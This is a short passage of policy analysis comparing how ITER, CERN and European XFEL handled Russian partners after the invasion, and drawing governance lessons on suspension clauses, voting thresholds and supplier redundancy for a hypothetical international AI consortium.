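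Legal form, dependence on parts and voting rules all pushed ITER and CERN in different directions, so comparing the two can't show how much each factor contributed. CERN's agreement with the Joint Institute is better evidence about voting rules, because CERN kept it during the same war even though a majority had voted to end it. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, gives some evidence about the company form, because it is a German company and Russia paid for about a quarter of its construction. After the invasion, it suspended cooperation with Russian institutes but didn't immediately remove its Russian shareholder.

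An AI consortium could avoid ITER's position by finding a second supplier for every essential component and letting members suspend a partner without that partner's vote. However, a majority could use a suspension clause against a member merely because it dislikes that member's government. Requiring both a two-thirds vote and a finding of breach by independent arbitrators would reduce that risk, but it would also give a hostile partner more time to copy the weights.
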